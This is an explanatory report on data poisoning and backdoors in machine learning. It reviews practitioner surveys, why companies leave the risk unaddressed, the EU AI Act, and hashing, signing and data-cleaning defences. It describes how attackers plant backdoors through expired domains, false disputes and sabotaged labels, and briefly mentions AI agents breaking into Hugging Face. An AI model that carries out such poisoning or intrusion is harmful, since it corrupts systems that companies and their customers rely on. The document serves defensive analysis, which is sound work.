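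There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The questionnaire offered no answer between 15% and 25%, which may partly explain why so few people appear in the middle of the range. Percentages may also be the wrong measure, given what Souly and colleagues later found about language models. If a company trains on ten million documents and takes 1% of them from the web, it uses 100,000 public documents, more than enough to include 250 bad ones.

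The 2024 survey also found that 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Securing its own data doesn't protect a company from poisoning that is already in a third-party model it uses.

In the survey's most relevant questions, Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack and how easily they could judge the quality of their training data. The answers, on a scale up to 100, formed a bell curve around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers decided that they contained too little information to analyse. Perhaps the participants didn't know, or found the questions unclear, or many simply left the slider near the middle.

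### Does knowing more help?

The evidence is mixed on whether companies are unprepared because their staff have never heard of these attacks. If that is the reason, training should be a fairly cheap remedy.

In the 2022 survey, 82% of participants said they knew about machine learning, but only 34.5% said they knew about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Those who knew about the attacks considered them more relevant, and their organisations had taken more protective measures (an average of 3.45 out of seven, compared with 2.72 for the others). This difference may be unreliable, since the main text and the appendix give different results for the same significance test. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people may read up on attacks after becoming worried about them.

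The seven measures ranged from documentation and written guidelines to security testing and incident response. A company with good documentation could score well without any plan for a poisoned model. The researchers analysed only each organisation's total, so their results don't show how many had an incident-response process for AI. Organisations had more measures if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely, or had used machine learning for longer. The number of employees made no measurable difference.

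The larger survey provides less evidence that training would help. Knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to who could access the training data. People with more general AI experience and companies with more mature projects took somewhat less of their data from public sources, but the correlations were weak (about −0.23 and −0.24).

For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) used an online questionnaire to ask practitioners whether they were familiar with each of four attacks, including poisoning, and whether they had done anything to prevent it. They briefly explained each attack in case participants knew it by another name. Overall awareness of security and privacy threats was relatively low. It rose with years spent working in machine learning, but academic education made no significant difference. This fits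 with the interviews of Mink and colleagues, who found that practitioners had little exposure to such attacks. Grosse and colleagues put the number of people Boenisch's team surveyed at 83, while Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, put it at 72.

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning online. They recruited some through posters at a cybersecurity conference in March 2023 and others through a message board for their university's alumni. Five of the 12 said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning the training data when asked what an attacker might do to one.

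The paper's main claim about professionals is that a background in security makes them more concerned about attacks on machine learning. This would be hard to establish with 12 participants, and the statistics also contain a mistake. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test takes a table of counts, such as how many people with and without security training gave each answer, and calculates how probable that table would be if training and answers were unrelated. It then adds the probability of every other possible table that is equally or less likely. The total is the p-value, which researchers usually want to be below 0.05.

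Kakkad and colleagues treated the probability of the table they observed as the p-value, without adding the probabilities of the other tables at least as extreme. Any single outcome can be improbable without being surprising. For example, the chance of getting exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is only about 2.5%, but that result would not be evidence that the coin is biased.

The appendix prints the counts, so it is possible to do the full test for the three correlations that the paper reports:

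| Participants' background | Value in the paper | Full Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the three is below 0.05. The value for privacy education is also miscalculated, since the formula printed beside it gives 0.177, not 0.001.

Even the result for security education, which comes closest, doesn't support the claim. The table behind it records how relevant participants thought security was to machine learning, not how worried they were about attacks. Three of the five participants without security education gave the top rating, "extremely relevant", compared with one of the seven who had studied security. The survey is useful as a collection of a dozen people's experiences, but it provides no good evidence that security training raises concern.

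### How far this applies to companies today

The 25 organisations that answered Microsoft's question are a small sample, but if they had been chosen at random, we could be fairly confident that between about 70% and 96% of all such organisations lacked the right tools. They weren't chosen at random, but the selection probably made the group look better prepared than companies in general, since it included no startups and many security firms. Grosse's team recruited for the 2022 survey partly in online communities for practitioners, including one devoted to a toolkit for defending models against attack. Nine people the team contacted declined after seeing the questionnaire, some because they felt they knew too little. Companies with nobody interested in the subject are likely to be missing from all these samples, and there is little reason to think they are better prepared.

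The same argument doesn't work for the number of attacks, because someone whose company has been attacked may be keener than others to fill in a survey about attacks, or may be forbidden to discuss it. The two cases from 2022 show that poisoning happens in companies and that insiders can do it, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. The interviews behind the "5 of 28" and "22 of 25" figures are at least six years old, so the figures can't be assumed to describe companies in 2026. Attitudes were already shifting by 2022, when Grosse and colleagues could no longer confirm that practitioners saw these attacks as futuristic. The 2026 paper doesn't provide newer data, at least for the participants who came from the 2023 conference. Companies also use machine learning differently now. In 2023 Grosse's team didn't send the questionnaire to people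 who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results have little bearing on businesses that mainly rent a language model or lightly fine-tune one.

All these studies also rely on self-reports. None tested whether a company's staff would detect a poisoned dataset. Respondents who have read about poisoning may still have no way to detect it, and some who have never heard the term may keep records careful enough to let them remove a bad batch of data quickly.

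A better survey would ask about facts a company can check. Can it list every source of the data behind its current model? Who can add or change a label, including customers and contractors? Has it kept last month's model, and how long would it take to restore it? When did someone last plant bad data as a test, and did anybody notice? The payments firm could answer most of these questions in a day, and its answers would show far more about its readiness than a rating out of 100.

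## Why do engineers and security staff leave the risk unaddressed?

In most companies, nobody has asked engineers to defend models against data poisoning, and many engineers have never heard that they might need to, so few have made a decision to leave a model undefended.

The best evidence on their reasons comes from a 2023 study by Mink, Kaur and colleagues. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* is based on interviews of about 80 minutes each with 21 data scientists and data engineers. The researchers recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. The participants worked in fields from banking to oil exploration and had one to 14 years of experience. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored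 their models for attacks.

These proportions come from 21 freelancers, so they are weak evidence about companies in general, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. The questions also covered every kind of attack on machine learning, so some answers concern inputs that fool a finished model rather than data poisoning. The interviews are useful mainly because the participants explained their answers at length.

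### Nobody requires it

Machine learning changes too fast for anyone to follow all of it, so the participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included poisoning. Their companies' security courses covered passwords and phishing. A few participants had earned security certificates because clients wanted to see them, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate for poisoning that a client could ask for.

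University teaching had not prepared participants much better. Three had come across the subject in a master's course. Each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also attributes practitioners' difficulty in judging how secure their own models are to the lack of university teaching.

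Several others had heard of these attacks only by chance, from a podcast or a Reddit post. Such sources tend to describe the attack but not the remedy, which is in research papers. One participant at a defence contractor guessed that one in ten of the practitioners they knew could read those papers. Colleagues often fill such gaps, and many of the companies held lunchtime talks or programming contests where people could learn from each other, but nobody could remember one that covered attacks on models.

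The defence contractor's team was the exception, because it saw such attacks "all the time". But even its clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the problem was real.

Several participants wanted to learn more about the attacks once the interviewer had explained them. Others were unmoved, including a data engineer who considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

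### Nobody can say how large the risk is

An engineer who wanted money for a defence would have to tell a manager how likely an attack is and how much it would cost the company. The participants had no way to find out. They tested their models for accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact. Some also tested by hand, and one promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model with an unusual input. Testing by hand is a good way to find a fragile model, but a tester is extremely unlikely to type in an attacker's trigger by chance.

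Monitoring after release was no better suited to detecting poisoning. Some participants tracked accuracy, some waited for clients to complain, and several did nothing. One participant's team occasionally compared its current data with data from a month earlier. That comparison might well reveal crude poisoning, such as the burst of near-identical files on VirusTotal, but probably not a few hundred poisoned rows among a million.

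Some participants underestimated the risk because they misunderstood how the attacks work. Several assumed their data was safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it. One, who built models that summarise contracts, said the team simply got the data from the client and trained on it.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, studied such ideas directly. They asked 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to draw their machine learning systems and show where an attack could happen. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says that the COVID-19 pandemic forced the researchers to hold them online, so the year is probably wrong.)

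Many of the 15 confused attacks on a model's learning with ordinary break-ins. One took "backdoor" to mean a malicious piece of Python code. Another thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, when the attacker could have uploaded the poison as an ordinary user. People who imagine poisoning as a break-in will expect their company's existing firewall to stop it, but a firewall doesn't keep out the poisoner at the payments firm, who is a customer.

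Nine of the 15 believed they already had some protection. They may have been partly right, because several companies had people check data or results for quality, which makes poisoning harder even if nobody intended it to. But Bieringer and colleagues also count retraining as a technique that makes attacks harder, and retraining can make poisoning easier. At the payments firm, bad rows enter the model when it is retrained every Monday.

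### Whose job is it?

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one said their company had a team for it. In the European interviews, four of the 15 participants also passed the responsibility to somebody else, such as a client or another team.

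One participant had removed private information from a dataset without being told to, because it seemed the right thing to do. Others said they only followed the company's rules, so where the rules don't mention poisoning, the company depends on employees to address it on their own initiative.

An employee who volunteered to address the risk couldn't do much alone, because dealing with a backdoor involves several departments. The backdoor enters when someone collects the data, the company has to stop it then or during training, and its effects appear only once the model is in use. Participants knew little about the stages before and after their own. Data scientists weren't sure how colleagues had gathered the data, and one data engineer didn't know what the models would use it for.

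The security team was usually even more removed from the data science team. A data scientist and manager in banking said the two teams had never worked on a project together and lived in "two different sets of worlds". This person wasn't very worried about attacks on models, because they expected the security team to be the first line of defence.

Neither study set out to interview security staff, so their views are less clear. Many of the analysts in the 2020 Microsoft interviews took the safety of popular machine learning toolkits for granted. If other security staff do the same, engineers are relying on a security team that is itself relying on the software. The payments firm's engineers may not know that the security staff could help them trace a group of suspicious accounts to one person.

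### Defences that engineers can't easily use

When asked how they would protect a model, many participants said they would look for a ready-made tool in the software they already used. None could name one, although several free toolkits existed by then. The alternative was to build a defence from a research paper, but one engineer said that reproducing published results was "never straightforward".

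They also expected a defence to take time and money. One said that project schedules were so short that nobody had the time or energy for it. The defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. Some people worried more about losing accuracy than about the money. One analyst said that a bank wouldn't accept any loss of accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt to the modellers. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse.

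Developers also have few remedies to offer each other. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 313,000 security posts from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. They read a sample of 753 and sorted the problems and suggested solutions by type. One post could contain several of each.

| Type | Problems | Suggested solutions |
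|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Of the 77 data problems, 48 concerned leaks or undisclosed collection of data. The other 29, which came from 3.7% of the posts, concerned data integrity, or whether the data can be trusted. Fewer than 1% of posts contained a data solution, and all six solutions were about keeping information confidential, so none would stop poisoning.

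The counts of six solutions and 77 problems don't show what share of the problems developers solved. Nguyen and colleagues classified solutions separately from problems, and a few posts about data integrity came with a fix that they had filed under another type. The integrity problems also weren't clearly attacks. In one, a user found links to phishing sites in an image dataset. In another, a model started inserting unwanted web links after someone fine-tuned it on badly processed data.

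Developers write about problems they notice, and the most common problem in the sample was incompatible software, which often caused a crash. A backdoor doesn't cause a crash, so the small number of data problems in the sample doesn't show that poisoning is rare. The sample also had few posts about projects that use tables of data, as the payments firm does.

### Is it reasonable to do nothing?

So far this looks like a story of neglect, but many of these companies may have their priorities about right.

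An attacker has to reach the training data to poison it. If a company trains only on records that its own staff and machines produce, the most likely attacker is an employee or an intruder, and either could usually do more harm by stealing the customer list or redirecting a payment.

Security staff also have more familiar attacks to deal with. Practitioners in the 2022 survey described far more data breaches and conventional attacks than cases of poisoning. There is no good figure for how much more common phishing is than poisoning, but an analyst with limited time would be sensible to spend it on phishing.

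Seven of the 15 people in the European study doubted that real attackers had the ability or any reason to attack their models, and one who worked on medical AI couldn't see what anyone would gain. A participant from a cybersecurity company had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems, but through semi-automated fraud that required no knowledge of the research on attacks. Bieringer and colleagues accept that this lack of concern may mean harmful attacks are still rare. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* adds that studies of attacks often use settings unlike those in real companies.

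Defences also have drawbacks that discourage their use. According to Mink and colleagues, defences with a mathematical guarantee often make a model less accurate or require a larger one, and many without a guarantee have failed against attackers who designed their attacks to get around them.

A small loss of accuracy can cost the payments firm more than a poisoning attack would. Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm faces 1,000 frauds a week, worth $100 each, and a defence lowers the share its model catches by one percentage point. The firm would miss ten more frauds a week and lose $52,000 a year. Now suppose an attacker with a backdoor sends 200 frauds and gets 190 through, when a clean model would have let through about 24. The extra loss is about $16,600. The defence would have to stop at least four such attacks a year to pay for itself, even if it never failed.

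Waiting may also be cheaper, because tools improve. Mink and colleagues recommend clear responsibilities, some basic training and light monitoring rather than any particular defence, partly because they can't be sure that today's defences will last.

This is a convincing reason not to buy a defence that damages the model, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because some precautions don't reduce accuracy. For example, the firm can restrict who may change labels and keep a copy of last month's model.

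The sum also depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. If the attacker could send 200 triggered frauds every week for a year, the loss would be about $860,000, and a perfect defence would be worth buying if the chance of such an attack were above 6% a year, but nobody at the firm knows whether it is. An engineer at one of the European companies, which let users upload pictures, said poisoning wasn't really a concern because the company hadn't seen much of it. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk from offensive pictures, because people can see them, but they probably wouldn't notice a backdoor.

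Most of the companies interviewed don't seem to have weighed any of this. Leaving the risk unaddressed could still happen to be the right decision, depending on the company.

#### A manufacturer with closed data

The case for giving data poisoning low priority largely holds for a factory that trains a model on its own sensor readings and inspectors' verdicts to spot faulty car parts. Normal access controls already apply to the people who could alter the data, and specialist tools would probably waste money.

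The factory should first check that its data really is closed. Many practitioners in the 2023 survey called their data inaccessible although some of it came from public sources. The factory may also have hired contractors to label its pictures, and could have the same trouble as the company whose labellers sabotaged the work. Checking should take about an afternoon.

#### A payments firm that learns from its users

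At the payments firm, outsiders write many of the rows and labels, so the argument that training data is closed to attackers fails. The firm still has some natural protection, because poisoning takes money and patience and some attacks would tend to undo themselves. If a backdoor let stolen cards through, many of their owners would dispute the charges. Payments with the trigger would then enter the training table labeled "fraud", and retraining on them would probably weaken the backdoor.

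An attack in the other direction wouldn't correct itself. Suppose someone disputes enough honest purchases at a rival's shop that the model learns to block the shop's customers. Blocked payments produce no disputes and no labels, so the firm would get little evidence that it was turning away honest people. The firm can reasonably refuse an expensive defence against backdoors, but it should check whether a small group of accounts is producing most of the disputes against one merchant. At one of the European companies, an employee said they didn't blindly trust users' feedback and would have to check the data by hand.

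#### An insurer that fine-tunes someone else's model

An insurer downloads a language model and fine-tunes it on letters from customers. It may protect those letters well, but it has never seen the data used to train the original model, so it can't tell whether outsiders could have accessed that data. Attackers also have more reason to poison a popular model, because doing so could affect every company that builds on it. Nguyen and colleagues write that developers often inherit weaknesses from such models without knowing much about where the models came from.

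The insurer may do nothing because it has no original training data to inspect, but it can still limit what the model is allowed to do. An attacker gains very little from a backdoor in a model that only sorts letters for people to read. If the model approves claims, the attacker could gain a great deal, so the insurer should have a person check the larger payments whatever the model recommends.

### What European law requires

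If engineers learn what others require of them, a legal duty might get them to address the risk where awareness alone hasn't. Privacy law is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Bieringer and colleagues didn't ask specifically about privacy, but participants often brought up the EU's data protection regulation, and one said it meant the company couldn't ignore security.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and medical devices. Providers must include measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data, according to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. Most of the companies in the interviews were doing less than this.

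The article also covers attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. (NIST uses that term for direct changes to a model's weights.) *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a European Commission report on the original proposal, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model is therefore probably responsible for the risks in that model too.

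Providers need these measures only "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Somebody in the company still has to judge how serious the risk of poisoning is, which the engineers in the interviews couldn't do. Technical standards should eventually make this easier by setting out how to comply.

Those standards weren't ready in time, and the EU has postponed the duties. Article 15 was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the date less than two weeks beforehand. According to the National Law Review, it came into force on 27 July. These are the new dates:

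| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish. But the delay also means an engineer who asks for a poisoning defence in October 2026 can't say that Article 15 already requires one. The nearest deadline is almost 14 months away, and the projects in the interviews were already short of time.

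The Omnibus made small changes to the duty on staff training, but companies that provide or use AI systems must still take measures to support their employees' "AI literacy". A company could use this training to teach its engineers about poisoning and its security staff about training data. It could also buy a general course on using chatbots sensibly, but that, like the password courses, would probably do little about poisoning.

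The payments firm may never face the Article 15 deadline, because the Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Unless a client, an insurer or another regulator asks about poisoning, the firm's engineers will have no more outside pressure to deal with it in 2028 than they have now.

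## Can provenance records and integrity checks keep poisoned data out?

Provenance records and integrity checks can keep out poisoned data that an attacker adds after somebody trustworthy has recorded what the data looked like. They do nothing about data that was already poisoned by then, which includes almost anything a dishonest customer sends to the payments firm.

Provenance records and integrity checks are still among the easier defences to justify. They don't change how a model trains, so a bank that won't accept any loss of accuracy has little reason to object, and security staff already use the same techniques to protect ordinary software.

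### Hashes, signatures and signed steps

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same code, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If the payments firm hashes its training table on Friday and gets the same code on Monday, the table hasn't been altered in between.

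The firm has to keep Friday's hash somewhere an intruder can't reach. Otherwise the intruder can edit the table, compute a new hash and save it over the old one.

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer signs the hash with a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these contents, but the contents may still be bad, and anyone who steals the key can sign poisoned files.

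A signed chain of processing steps also records how a file was made. Suppose one program at the payments firm exports the week's payments as table A, a second cleans table A to make table B, and a third trains Monday's model on table B. Each program signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output. A checker then confirms that each step's output hash matches the next step's input hash. If an intruder edits table B between cleaning and training, the hashes won't match.

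A signed provenance record is only a claim by its signer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a Coalition for Secure AI paper by employees of Google, NVIDIA and other technology companies, recommends that customers first decide whose claims they trust, and stop trusting anyone who turns out to have made a false one.

A sceptical customer can sometimes test a claim about how ordinary software was built by rebuilding it from the same source code and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this doesn't work for models, because training twice on the same data doesn't produce identical weights. The customer therefore can't use a model's hash to check whether the signed record describes how the model was really trained.

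### Tools for data and models

DVC and lakeFS, two tools for managing datasets, save a fixed snapshot of a dataset each time someone commits a new version, and a team can record which snapshot each training run used. With either tool, the payments firm could identify which rows went into last Monday's model. But a snapshot keeps any poisoned rows along with the clean ones. Cesarano and Monperrus also warn that an outside supplier may change how it cleans its data without announcing a new version, so the firm should record the state of the lists it buys each time they arrive.

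For models, the main tool is a free signing program from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. A model often consists of several files, so the program hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. To verify the model, a customer's computer hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the list. The signature counts as valid only if every file matches.

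Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that signing a model and verifying it each take one command. The customer has to tell the verification program whose signature to expect, because an attacker can also sign a model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could otherwise alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading it.

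Google (2025), which helped to build the program, says the guarantee is that the user has "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This would protect the insurer in the earlier example if somebody broke into the website where it gets its language model, but not if the developers had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text, because the signature would still be genuine.

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Companies already use them for software, often in an international standard format called SPDX, and an AI version adds the datasets and models that went into a system. The need for one became clear in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind many image generators. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the models derived from it. Companies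 would face the same problem if a popular dataset were found to contain a backdoor.

But a list is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) note in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that attackers can forge these lists and tamper with provenance records to disguise poisoned data. A very detailed list may also help an attacker choose a target.

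Some researchers want to attest the whole training run, so that customers don't have to rely on the developer's account of it. One approach is to train inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement about which program ran. Intel's Project Atlas is an early tool for recording a model's history in signed form. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing formats for signed steps fit this job poorly because they can't represent a model with several parent models, trained at different companies by processes that never repeat exactly. If the training table was poisoned, even a perfect attestation would prove only that the model had learned from that table.

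### What the US agencies and their partners recommend

The fullest official guidance is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as defence contractors and power companies.

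The agencies recommend using authoritative sources where possible and keeping a signed ledger of every change to the data. The ledger should be append-only, so people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Companies should hash data in storage and in transit and sign the original version, and whoever changes the data later should sign the new version. Before each training run, companies should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the whole database.

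The payments firm would need the full ledger, because its labels change for legitimate reasons. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, as at Stripe, disputes could change the labels of about 1,000 rows in a million after the firm first records them. The table's hash would then change every week even if nobody had attacked it, so the firm would have to check that each changed row had a signed entry in the ledger. This check would expose an intruder's direct edits to the table, but not a customer's false dispute of an honest purchase, because the dispute would produce a valid entry.

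The agencies suggest asking outside suppliers of data and models to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data". This is a weak assurance, because a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can truthfully sign it.

Material that programs collect directly from the web has no trusted original to hash, so one suggested defence is to rely on agreement between sites. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them. Organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly are advised not to use it for now.

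The sheet also gives two less reliable pieces of advice. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made almost no difference to the backdoors they tested. The other is to treat gradual changes in a model's performance as natural drift and abrupt ones as a likely attack. This might catch a crude attack but not a backdoor, and a new fraud method could also cause an abrupt change.

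### A dataset made of links

The expired-domain attack on image datasets illustrates the uses and limits of hashes. Suppose a curator publishes links to a million pictures in January, each with a caption and a hash of the picture as it was that day. In September, a company downloads the pictures, hashes them again, and discards any that don't match, as the agencies recommend.

| What happened to the picture | Does the hash match? | What the company does |
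|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Keeps a good picture |
| An attacker bought the domain in June and replaced the picture | No | Discards a poisoned picture |
| The site's owner compressed the picture so the page would load faster | No | Discards a good picture |
| An attacker had put a poisoned picture there before January | Yes | Keeps a poisoned picture |

The check works very well against the attacker who arrives in June, because every replaced picture fails it, however carefully made. The company doesn't need to know what a poisoned picture looks like.

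A strict integrity check discards a lot of good data. In LAION-400M, it would have discarded the roughly 180 million pictures that Carlini and colleagues found had changed, about 44% of the dataset. If an attacker had replaced 40,000 pictures by buying expired domains, about one in 4,500 of the discarded pictures would have been poisoned.

The company can tolerate that ratio because it can discard the pictures without looking at them. The ratio would be unworkable if people had to review each one, as they would with flagged payments. The drawback is a smaller dataset that probably over-represents websites nobody has updated.

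The company could use a more tolerant hash, which ignores small differences such as those caused by compression. But clean-label attacks on images can also rely on small changes to the pixels, so such a hash might miss them.

A hash can't detect the picture that was malicious before January, because the curator recorded the poisoned version as the original and later checks will match it for years. A signature on a Wikipedia snapshot would fail in the same way if someone vandalised an article just before the snapshot. The agencies propose that Wikipedia randomise the order in which it copies articles, or hold back edits until volunteers have had time to review them. They concede that holding back edits works only if reviewers notice the bad ones, and that subtle ones are harder to catch.

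A hash check can't flag a Poison Fountain page the first time a crawler saves it, because there is no earlier hash to compare it with. If the crawler downloaded the page again, the hashes would not match, since no two of Poison Fountain's pages are the same.

### Who uses these controls?

NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the signing project, says that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, is also adopting the standard. Adoption seems slow elsewhere. Batzolis and colleagues write that no signing standard is widely adopted and that many models therefore reach users without any integrity check.

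It is also unclear how many customers verify existing signatures, which offer no protection unless someone checks them. The Coalition for Secure AI describes NVIDIA's signing as a success but does not say how many downloads were checked.

Signing is less developed for datasets than for models, although datasets matter more for poisoning. *From Model to Trust*, a talk at the SciPy conference in July 2025, presented a way to extend model signing to datasets. In September, the Coalition for Secure AI still wrote that the method could cover datasets "once the software components are in place".

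That same month, three researchers held a one-day meeting on software supply chains with ten practitioners from eight companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming anyone. Although their companies actively work on software security, many of the practitioners still found provenance difficult for ordinary software. They described huge volumes of signed records, the chore of replacing keys, and the need to verify files across several systems and over many years.

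Many were also unsure how to apply SLSA, a widely known framework that grades how well a company protects and records its software builds. More basically, they didn't always know which automated job had built a particular file, and a signature is of little use if the job that produced it is unknown.

On AI, participants discussed recording the sources of training data, keeping hashes and signing individual training steps. Rahman and colleagues list these as new ideas and don't report that any of the companies used them. Teams often relied on contracts and internal checks when choosing a model from another company.

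Ten people can't represent the whole industry. But if specialists struggle to verify where their software comes from, the payments firm's engineers are unlikely to do better with training data.

### What could Hugging Face's users check?

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the main hosts of public datasets and models.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, which it had "verified clean". This may be because public files are much harder to verify. A company knows what its own packages should contain, but users legitimately change their datasets and models all the time.

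Hugging Face published a longer report on 27 July. According to Dubach's summary on a personal website, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised change to code and no unauthorised package that reached users. Dubach rightly cautions that this doesn't mean the intruders had no write access, since they had obtained permission to write to some systems.

The July disclosure advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It didn't suggest checking any files, and users' ability to do so depended on what they had done beforehand. A company that had recorded a dataset's hash before the break-in could download the dataset again and compare the hashes. If the publisher had signed a model, a customer who knew whose signature to expect could verify it without relying on Hugging Face. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that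 signing completely eliminates the risk from a compromised host, which is roughly true for customers who verify the signature.

Someone who downloaded an unsigned dataset for the first time that week had no independent way to check it. They had to trust Hugging Face's investigation, which may well have been right.

### Which attackers do these controls stop?

| Attacker | Do the controls stop the attack? |
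|---|---|
| An intruder who edits the payments firm's stored table | Yes, if the firm checks before training and the intruder can't sign changes |
| Someone who buys an expired domain | Yes, if the curator hashed the original picture |
| Someone who breaks into a host and swaps a model | Yes, if the publisher signed the model and the customer verifies it |
| Someone who poisons a supplier's data before the supplier signs it | No |
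| An employee with permission to sign changes | No, but the ledger shows who signed |
| A labeller who deliberately enters wrong labels | No, but the ledger shows who entered them |
| A customer who disputes honest purchases | No, but the ledger shows which account did it |

The factory that trains on its own sensor readings would benefit most from these controls, because intruders are a large part of its remaining risk. The payments firm would benefit less, because it could protect its table from tampering and still train on hundreds of false disputes, each with an accurate record of its origin.

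Batzolis and colleagues make the same point about annotators, who can corrupt data as they create it. Any labels sabotaged by the resentful labellers in the 2022 survey would still have had valid signatures. Signing might have discouraged them, since it would have put a name on each bad label, which would also help an investigator later.

To stop such people in advance, a company has to test whether the data is true. Participants at the September 2025 meeting discussed having two people review each change to a program. A company could similarly give a random sample of items to a second labeller who can't see the first labeller's answers. This would probably expose someone who mislabels a large share of their work, though not someone who mislabels a few carefully chosen items.

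The payments firm can't ask a second customer whether the first one's dispute was honest. But it could rely on agreement, as the agencies do, by limiting how much disputes against a merchant influence the model until they come from accounts that share no cards, devices or addresses. An attacker could get around this by opening more accounts, but each would need its own card and purchases, so the attack would cost more.

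## How do tools look for poisoned examples in a training set, and what do they miss?

Tools that clean training data look for examples that are malformed, have doubtful labels, differ from the rest, or leave an unusual pattern inside a trained model. They work best on poison that is crude or plentiful, and often miss poison that is rare or closely resembles clean data.

None of them can check a downloaded model whose training data the company has never seen.

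### Format and distribution checks

A schema check confirms that data has the expected form. At the payments firm, it would reject a row with a negative amount, a country code that doesn't exist, or a label other than "fraud" or "genuine". A distribution check compares this week's table with earlier ones on measures such as the average amount, the share of payments from each country and the number of disputes.

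These checks detect poison only if it changes the form of the data or its totals. They take minutes on an ordinary computer and don't need a trained model, so companies have little reason to skip them.

A customer who buys something through the normal checkout and then disputes the charge creates a correctly formatted row. The totals are unlikely to reveal it either. Suppose one merchant category receives 20,000 of a million weekly payments. That number typically varies by about 140 from week to week by chance alone, enough to hide 100 poisoned payments. The firm would do better to watch individual merchants, since 100 extra payments would stand out at a shop that normally takes 40 a week. But if the firm has 50,000 merchants and investigates the most unusual 0.1% each week, it will have 50 weekly cases, and most will be caused by sales or holidays.

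The makers of web-scale image datasets run similar checks. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the process behind LAION-5B. The process starts with 20 to 30 billion pairs of pictures and text, removes broken files and duplicates, and then uses a model to discard pictures that don't match their text, which leaves 5.85 billion pairs. A clean-label poison would pass these checks because its picture matches its text.

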